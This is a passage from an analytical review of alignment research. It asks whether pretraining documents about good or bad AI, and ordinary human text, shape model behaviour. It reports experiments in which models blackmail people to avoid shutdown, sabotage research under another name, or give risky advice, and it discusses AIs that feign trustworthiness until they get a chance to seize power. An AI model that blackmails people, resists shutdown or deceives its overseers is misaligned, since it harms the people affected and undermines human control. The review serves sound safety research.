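| Textbook, "AI assistant" | 19.7 | 29.2 | 67% |
| Textbook, HHH | 16.8 | 24.2 | 69% |

Documents with the wrong message therefore produced between a third and two-thirds of the benefit of documents with the right message. The share was higher on the textbook questions, as we would expect if familiarity with the subject carries over to new scenarios better than the message does.

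Some of this difference may come from better reading comprehension, since thousands of documents about such scenarios could easily help a small model follow the questions. A model that ignores a question's content picks the misaligned option half the time. If the unfiltered model ignored the content of a third of the textbook questions and otherwise behaved like the model with bad-AI documents, it would score 29%, which is its actual score.

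The improvement may also have started before post-training. The misalignment rate of the model trained on bad-AI documents fell substantially over the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, even though its data still contained the same proportion of those documents. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain this. Midtraining introduced the multiple-choice practice questions, so better comprehension may again be the reason.

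Comprehension is less likely to explain OpenAI's results, which came from a much more capable model. On OpenAI's chat evaluations, both document-trained models matched or beat the model without documents, and the kind of document made little difference on all but two evaluations. One exception was the benchmark of difficult trade-offs, where the model trained on bad-AI documents did better than the one trained on good-AI documents. The researchers say they have no good explanation for results like this.

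### Where the message made a difference

Blackmail was the other exception. Models trained on either kind of document did better than the untreated model, but good-AI documents helped more. On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on bad-AI documents scored below the untreated model even after reinforcement learning. Familiarity alone can't explain that result, because it should have helped both document-trained models.

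The late insertions by Tice and colleagues are stronger evidence that the message matters. Models that received bad-AI documents only in midtraining or in the last 1% of training ended post-training about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model on article questions with no system prompt. They were also worse on both sets of questions with every system prompt, though only by 3 or 4 points on the textbook questions with the "AI assistant" prompt.

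A little algebra helps to compare these cases. Let s be the improvement that comes from the subject, g the further improvement from a good message and b the harm from a bad one. If the effects simply add up,

benefit of good-AI documents = s + g

benefit of bad-AI documents = s − b

Subtracting the second from the first gives g + b, the total effect of the message. But two equations can't fix three unknowns. If neither g nor b is negative, s must lie somewhere between the two measured benefits. These are the figures for article questions with no system prompt:

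| Documents added | s + g | s − b | g + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 21.7 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Midtraining only | 10.7 | −9.7 | 20.4 |
| Last 1% of training | 19.7 | −10.8 | 30.5 |

In the main experiment, the documents' subject improved the result by at least 8 points. In the late runs, it may have had no effect or even done harm. The message had more than twice as much effect when the documents came in the last 1% of training as when they were spread throughout, even though the late runs used one-eleventh as many tokens. Perhaps a model needs long exposure to benefit from the subject but is influenced most by a message it has seen recently. However, the runs differed in both timing and number of tokens, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, and each condition had only one training run.

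The Dispatch experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* shows that the documents' message can strongly affect a model's behavior when the subject stays the same. Two models were trained on separate sets of documents about AI clerks assigning trading voyages, and each set taught a different rule for choosing a crew. After identical fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, each model followed the rule in its own documents at least 90% of the time. One of the rules was called the Charter. When the researchers raised the price of the correct crew under the Charter relative to the cheapest crew, the Charter-trained model's choices hardly changed, as expected if it had learned that price plays no part.

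In Dispatch, however, the later training favoured neither rule, so only the documents could determine which one the model followed. When later training already favours one behaviour, as ordinary post-training favours good conduct, the documents may only need to make the model familiar with the subject.

### Salience and toxic text

OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind make the model draw more readily on concepts related to alignment failures. The model might then need fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. However, their reinforcement learning rewarded correct maths, code and reasoning and included no safety training, so it isn't clear what would have taught the good behaviour.

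The salience hypothesis has some support from earlier work on toxic language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a different group from the one behind the cheese experiment, argue that a model can suppress toxicity more cleanly if it represents toxicity clearly. A network has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length 1), the researchers define entanglement as

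Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement value of 0 means a concept's direction is independent of the others, and 1 means it coincides with one of them. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs other concepts that share its direction. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added data about it.

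They then trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points, with two training runs at each level. To test how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the activity of each attention head (a small component of the network) while the model read toxic and harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about 1 point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but more heads had highly accurate classifiers. Those are the heads that matter for steering, a method that shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept as it writes.

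The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model when untreated, but less toxic after every treatment. Its toxicity score of 2.6 under strong steering somewhat overstates the benefit, because steering that strong noticeably damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering on this model, which scored 8.2, and strong steering on the clean one, which scored 19.8 and did about the same damage. With steering, the benefit was largest at 10% 4chan data and shrank at higher percentages.

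Tice and colleagues cite this work as a possible reason why their model trained on bad-AI documents improved so much in post-training. The DPO result is the most relevant because it was large and Tice and colleagues also used DPO. The SFT result was under 2 points, and neither study's post-training included reinforcement learning. Toxicity is also visible in the words, so it may be easier for a model to represent than deception or power-seeking, which depend on what the AI knows and intends. Salience also doesn't explain the lasting harm from the late insertions.

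The effect of harmful documents may also depend on the text that accompanies them. Labelled toxic text and the rewritten text in *Safety Pretraining* both gave the model some indication of what was wrong. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, keeping harmful documents and adding short first-person comments on them made models more resistant to jailbreaks than filtering the documents out.

### Bad behaviour confined to a special mode

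O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to make documents about bad AI useful. Training data sometimes teaches a skill and a bad habit together, when developers want the model to keep only the skill. In an existing technique called inoculation prompting, developers instruct the model to misbehave during that training and drop the instruction afterwards. The model can then learn the bad habit as a response to the instruction.

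The new method replaces the instruction with an invented token whose meaning the model learns only from documents. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode named by this token. In the documents, AIs behave badly inside the mode, and commentary explains that they behave well outside it. After general instruction tuning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the mode. They then tested it without the token.

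The best-known version of the documents covered three kinds of misconduct: risky advice, AIs going rogue, and AIs helping malicious users. The model trained on them gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the matching baseline. It averaged 17% on six broader tests of misalignment, compared with 41% for the baseline. It still picked up harmless habits from the training data, such as answering in German. Documents that covered only rogue AIs or only misuse also reduced risky advice, so the effect extended to misconduct they didn't describe.

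The researchers also tested documents that kept the format but changed what the AI did in the mode. In one set, the AI steered every conversation to baking, and in another to the Golden Gate Bridge. In a third, it faced temptations and behaved well both inside and outside the mode. On average, these documents reduced risky advice by about 9 points and broader misalignment by about 13, while the documents about misconduct reduced them by about 32 and 20. If both averages use the same baseline, roughly 30% of the reduction in risky advice and two-thirds of the reduction in broader misalignment didn't depend on describing misconduct. Much of that share may come from simply having a special mode to attach the bad advice to.

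Under reinforcement learning, the documents' content mattered more. The researchers rewarded models for dangerous advice, and without a countermeasure, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. In the model trained on documents about all three kinds of misconduct, misalignment outside the mode stayed near zero in every run. Documents about a single kind of misconduct only slowed its spread, and the baking, bridge and good-behaviour documents often failed to contain it. This is good evidence that the content of documents can affect a model's behaviour even when training strongly rewards bad behaviour, although the reward favoured the same behaviour inside the mode as the documents did.

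The method is not yet reliable. Inoculation prompting worked at least as well in most comparisons. The documents did little for a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and at 550 billion parameters, documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as those about misconduct. Bad behaviour also increased without the special token when a prompt described the model as "an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, even prompts that negated the original instruction often brought out the misconduct.

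### Missing the "not"

More documents didn't always help either. In a separate series of runs, the rates were lowest with 300 million tokens, at 26% for risky advice and 19% on the broader tests. With 1.8 billion tokens, they were 38% and 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of negation neglect, in which models have trouble learning negated and conditional statements from pretraining-style text, but they haven't tested this explanation. They cite *Negation Neglect*, a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, which they say found that the difficulty extends to safety-relevant behaviour. A document saying that an AI deceives people only in a special mode might then partly teach the model that AIs deceive people.

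Negation neglect would also help explain why good and bad documents can have similar effects. In the documents from Tice and colleagues, which OpenAI reused, the AI takes one action and the text explains why it avoided the other. A model that learned both actions but not which one the AI chose would learn much the same thing from either set.

Before post-training, models that saw good-AI documents late in training chose the misaligned action 1% of the time, compared with 73% for models that saw bad-AI documents late, so the models had clearly learned which choice the documents described. They might still lose that detail sooner than the general subject, either during later training or on tests that resemble the documents less.

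### A control with no moral direction

Measuring s directly would require a third set of documents with the same subject and no message. These documents could use the same scenarios, options, document types and writing models, but end before the AI decides, or give the technical details and leave out which action it took. Using equal numbers of good and bad endings would be simpler, but a model may learn more from one kind than the other, so the two messages might not cancel out.

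All the models would then need identical reinforcement learning, ideally with several training runs each and tests before, during and after it. If only the subject matters, the neutral documents should help as much as the other two sets. If only the message matters, the model trained on neutral documents should score like the untreated one, with the good-AI and bad-AI models on either side. If both matter, the neutral model should score between the good-AI and bad-AI models but differ from the untreated one.

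The existing comparisons come close to separating the documents' message from their subject, but none fully does. OpenAI's untreated model skipped the document stage, so it lacked both the extra text and the subject. The control in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained on the same amount of text, but on unrelated topics. The good-behaviour documents from O'Brien and colleagues share the subject of misconduct, but they have their own message, that the AI stays aligned in every mode.

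A second round of reinforcement learning that rewards misconduct would further distinguish the explanations. If salience makes a concept easier to learn about in either direction, all three sets of documents should help the model learn misconduct faster. If good-AI documents give the model a character, a model trained on them should learn misconduct more slowly than one trained on neutral documents.

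## What the experiments say about ordinary human text

The optimistic argument is about the ordinary writing that people produce for their own reasons, not documents written to order. For that writing to make a model behave decently even in situations its developers never considered, four things have to be true:

1. Human text favours decent conduct.
2. A model trained on human text takes on that tendency, and doesn't only learn about it.
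3. The tendency survives post-training.
4. The tendency decides what the model does where post-training taught it nothing relevant.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Early data can shape a model's dispositions without making them good. If developers can write documents that give a model better expectations than the web does, that would, if anything, count slightly against ordinary human text as a source of good expectations, because it would mean the model had room for improvement.

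Most of the experiments test whether early data matters and whether developers can improve on it. These include the experiments with documents about well-behaved AI, Anthropic's constitution documents, the cheese experiment and the trading clerk's rulebook. A few experiments varied natural text by filtering out writing about AI, filtering out harmful text or adding posts from 4chan. But they changed only a small part of the corpus, and every model still trained on a huge amount of ordinary human writing. None of the experiments directly tested the effect of that writing by removing something like advice columns, memoirs and court reports, then checking whether the finished model behaved worse.

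The untreated control models provide some evidence, because they weren't trained on documents designed to improve their behaviour. Anthropic's control blackmailed in 65% of trials after light fine-tuning on general chat, and the standard model in *Safety Pretraining* complied with 44% of harmful requests before post-training. However, researchers choose tests like these because ordinary models fail them, so the results probably make default behaviour look worse than it is in everyday use.

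### Text about people and text about machines

Alex Turner's hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment concerns only human text about AI, so it is compatible with optimism about the rest of human text. A model could learn that people are mostly honest and AIs mostly aren't, and then behave dishonestly because it has been told it is an AI.

Tice and colleagues don't measure how much of the web's writing about AI is negative. Even a count might not settle which actions a model would learn to predict, because stories need conflict, and an action the author condemns can still be the likely next event. If a character finds a compromising email in the first chapter, a good predictor of stories should assign a high probability to somebody using it for blackmail, even if the author disapproves.

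The model that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered data comes closest to testing the effect of human text with little discussion of AI. It chose the misaligned action on 31% of article questions and 22% of textbook questions, compared with 45% and 40% for the unfiltered model. Guessing would give 50%, so both models favoured the aligned action, the filtered model much more strongly.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how far. Suppose a model always chooses the aligned action on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. It then chooses the misaligned action at a rate of (1 − k)/2, so

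k = 1 − 2 × misaligned rate

| Model | k, article questions | k, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 11% | 21% |
| Filtered | 38% | 57% |

This result moderately supports the optimistic argument. The filtered model was trained without documents about well-behaved AI, had no post-training, and was told in the test that it was an AI. Its preference for the aligned action presumably came in part from what people write about honesty, trust and legitimate authority.

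But some of the preference may have other causes. The filter removed documents that mentioned a robot alongside a negative word and could keep those that mentioned a robot without one, so the remaining writing about machines may have been disproportionately favourable. The wording of the misaligned options also tends to make them easy to recognise. In the question about designing a successor, the misaligned option includes deceiving evaluators, and a model could avoid it because those words have bad associations. In a real task, nobody describes the options that way. A 31% rate of choosing misaligned actions would also be terrible in a finished product, even if it is lower than guessing would produce.

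The results of TRAIT, a personality test, are less encouraging, because the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one. In one question, a person asks an AI whether it's okay to destroy someone's business as payback. Two of the four answers recommend talking it over or improving one's own business, and the other two recommend hacking the rival's systems or spreading rumours. Plenty of human writing discusses revenge without mentioning AI. If a model with little idea of how AI behaves fell back on human decency, the filtered model should have done at least as well as the unfiltered one.

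The model trained without talk of AI scored worse on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suggest that its answers moved closer to chance because it poorly understood how an "AI system" should behave. Its scores on the five broad personality traits were also closer to chance, which they interpret as a neutral expectation of AI. On this evidence, removing talk of AI leaves a model with weak expectations about how AI behaves, rather than good ones learned from text about people.

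That is hard to reconcile with its 22% on the textbook questions. The misalignment questions may have been easier because their options often state the motive for each action, but this is a guess. Asking the same models the same questions with a human character in place of the AI would show whether they had learned decent conduct but failed to apply it to machines.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

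A model can have learned that people condemn blackmail and still commit it. Kutasov and colleagues give an example of the reasoning that leads to blackmail in their tests. The model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and calls the situation an ethical grey area, but goes ahead because its instructions tell it to serve American interests, which it couldn't do after being shut down. It had probably learned the norm from human text, but gave more weight to its assigned goal.

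The model's reasoning looks very different after fine-tuning on conversations that advise users about ethical dilemmas. In the published example, the model works through five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and notes that the company's leaders had approved the shutdown. The fine-tuning used only 3 million tokens, surely too few to teach ethics from scratch, so the model must have drawn on ideas it already had. This supports the view that pretraining supplies much of the material for decent behaviour.

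The way Anthropic made those conversations suggests that the material isn't enough by itself. Claude first drafted its advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in view. Training on the unrevised drafts left the misalignment rate at 19%, not far below the original model's 22%. The rewriting step reduced that rate by a factor of 19. Claude could write the better answers, but it needed a written standard to compare its drafts with.

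### Differences that nobody planted

The studies of synthetic documents can't show whether tendencies from ordinary pretraining survive later training. One way to find out is to compare existing models with different pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

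The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data. One set, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks, and the other, Tulu-2, consists of longer conversations with an assistant.
2. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset, three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models.
3. They measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias.
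4. They checked whether the models' lists of 32 scores grouped more closely by pretraining or by instruction data.

The models grouped more closely by pretraining than by instruction data. On the silhouette score, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no real grouping, pretraining scored 0.104, instruction data 0.028 and random labels 0.014. All three scores are low. On average, two models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than two with different pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. The paper's conclusion that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases" is stronger than these numbers justify.

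Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. This is useful support because their own fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their pretraining data may not account for all of the difference between them.

Belief bias occurs when a conclusion's plausibility affects whether a model accepts a logically valid argument. On one measure of it, the pretrained models showed little bias, with OLMo scoring 0.04 and T5 scoring −0.03. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction as after the original tuning. Pretraining therefore seems to have affected which way later training pushed the models, which fits the steering view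 better than the idea that pretraining leaves a lasting mark.

These are biases in judgement, and the later training involved no reinforcement learning. People have these biases too, and if models get them from human text, they can presumably get other human failings from it.

### Values inside the reward

A study of reward models comes closer to testing values. A reward model scores answers, and developers often use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They usually build it by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

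Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion (closeness to other people), such as "love" and "friends". On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma were about communion and none were about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the models rank these values differently.

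The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave to these words. They also compared the assistant versions by running the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty backwards. If Llama were the result of training Gemma on some reward r, that reward would be

r(y) = β log[π_Llama(y) / π_Gemma(y)] + a constant

The ratio of the two models' probabilities can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. When the tokens were ranked as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistant models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

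Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly 100,000 pairs or more, they could mitigate it. But a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A striking gap also remained between another group's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs. That group used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and the method may also have preserved the model's values.

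The bias is therefore durable but not permanent. Christian and colleagues started from assistant versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the gap in their own runs may come from the companies' post-training, although the pretrained versions already showed it. Their test also measures preferences among single words, and a reward model that scores the word "freedom" highly won't necessarily reward an agent for respecting people's freedom.

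Even so, the result complicates the view that reward outweighs pretraining. A reward that comes from a language model, unlike one from a unit test, can carry some of that model's pretraining with it. When Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used their preference model to choose training examples for the blackmail problem, it worked even worse than keeping examples in which the assistant behaved well. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was bad at recognising appropriate behaviour in those situations. Training on a preference model's scores may therefore fail to correct the mistakes it shares with the model being trained.

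Both studies support the claim that ordinary differences in pretraining can outlast later training. Neither shows that what lasts is good, since love and freedom are both respectable answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a contrary result, in which animal documents lost their advantage after 5,000 unrelated examples. This is weak evidence about human text in general, because they used only a few thousand documents, whereas people express a common norm throughout the corpus.

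### What fills the gaps in safety training

Anthropic's account of the Claude 4 blackmail is the most direct evidence on whether pretraining governs behaviour where post-training is silent. Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
- The behaviour had spread from other parts of training, such as training for capabilities.
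- Safety training had gaps, and within them Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

The researchers now think the gaps were "largely responsible" for the problem, partly because better safety examples reduced it, as did the constitution documents and stories. Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model, which they take as evidence that post-training wasn't the cause.

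The last step is weaker than the others. The reinforcement learning used environments aimed at harmlessness, so its results can't rule out that training for capabilities caused the problem. The model that blackmailed someone to keep serving American interests could have learned from other tasks to put its goal first. The success of the stories doesn't identify the cause either, because good examples might improve the model's behavior whatever the cause was.

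An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues gives more specific support. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, but significantly more often when it had a randomly chosen name. Their explanation is that safety training had attached good conduct to a character named Claude, so under another name the model was more likely to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and act as it expected an AI in that story would.

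There are other possible explanations. An unfamiliar name might make the scenario look more like fiction, and assistants also learn in post-training to play the characters users ask for. Sonnet 4's pretraining data presumably also included text about earlier Claude models, so the name could carry good associations that didn't come from safety training. The researchers think the bad expectations most likely came from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without science fiction in its data.

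If Anthropic's diagnosis is right, it supports the optimistic claim that pretraining matters where safety training has gaps, but weakens the claim that its influence is good, because in these scenarios it made the model behave badly. An optimist could reply that the bad behavior came from stories about AI, not from human norms in general. That may be true, but developers deploy these models as AIs, so the expectations attached to AI characters are the ones that matter.

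### Is a prior that needs editing good news?

Roger Dearnaley, a long-standing advocate of shaping pretraining data, finds this kind of evidence hopeful. In Dearnaley's view, a base model can play a huge range of characters, nearly all of them human or fictional, in proportions that roughly match its training text. Early assistant training narrows that range, and the result depends heavily on the balance between trustworthy AIs and AIs that only pretend to be trustworthy. Dearnaley argues that developers can shift this balance through the pretraining data, and that because good depictions of AI are scarce, adding more of them is easier than filtering out all the bad ones.

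Critics can accept all of this and still reject the optimistic argument that ordinary human writing would make a model decent. If the prior learned from that writing needs correction with machine-written text, the model is not aligned by default. I think the critics are right about that. Dearnaley's case supports the claims that early data matters and that developers can improve it, but recommending so much editing would make little sense if web text already made models decent.

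The optimists can reasonably reply that a model needs little correction. Anthropic got a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories, and the pretrained model that wrote them could portray an AI with good character before it had any assistant training. Much of what the correction relied on therefore came from pretraining, although people had to write the constitution and ask for the stories.

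A harder objection is that a story about a well-behaved AI, whether human-written or synthetic, fits both an AI with good values and one that is waiting for a better opportunity. If the two would behave identically in every story, more stories can't help tell them apart. Dearnaley suggests including stories about AIs that have been in use for many years and could have seized power but never did. Those stories would be evidence against the kind of AI that would have taken such opportunities, but not against one patient enough to let them pass.

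Human writing may be more useful here than stories about AI. People have left a large record of what they do when nobody is watching, in diaries, confessions, biographies and trial transcripts. It includes plenty of hypocrisy, but also people who kept promises they could have broken without consequences. Nobody has tested whether a model learns from this record to distinguish behaving well for good reasons from behaving well for bad ones, and applies that distinction to itself.
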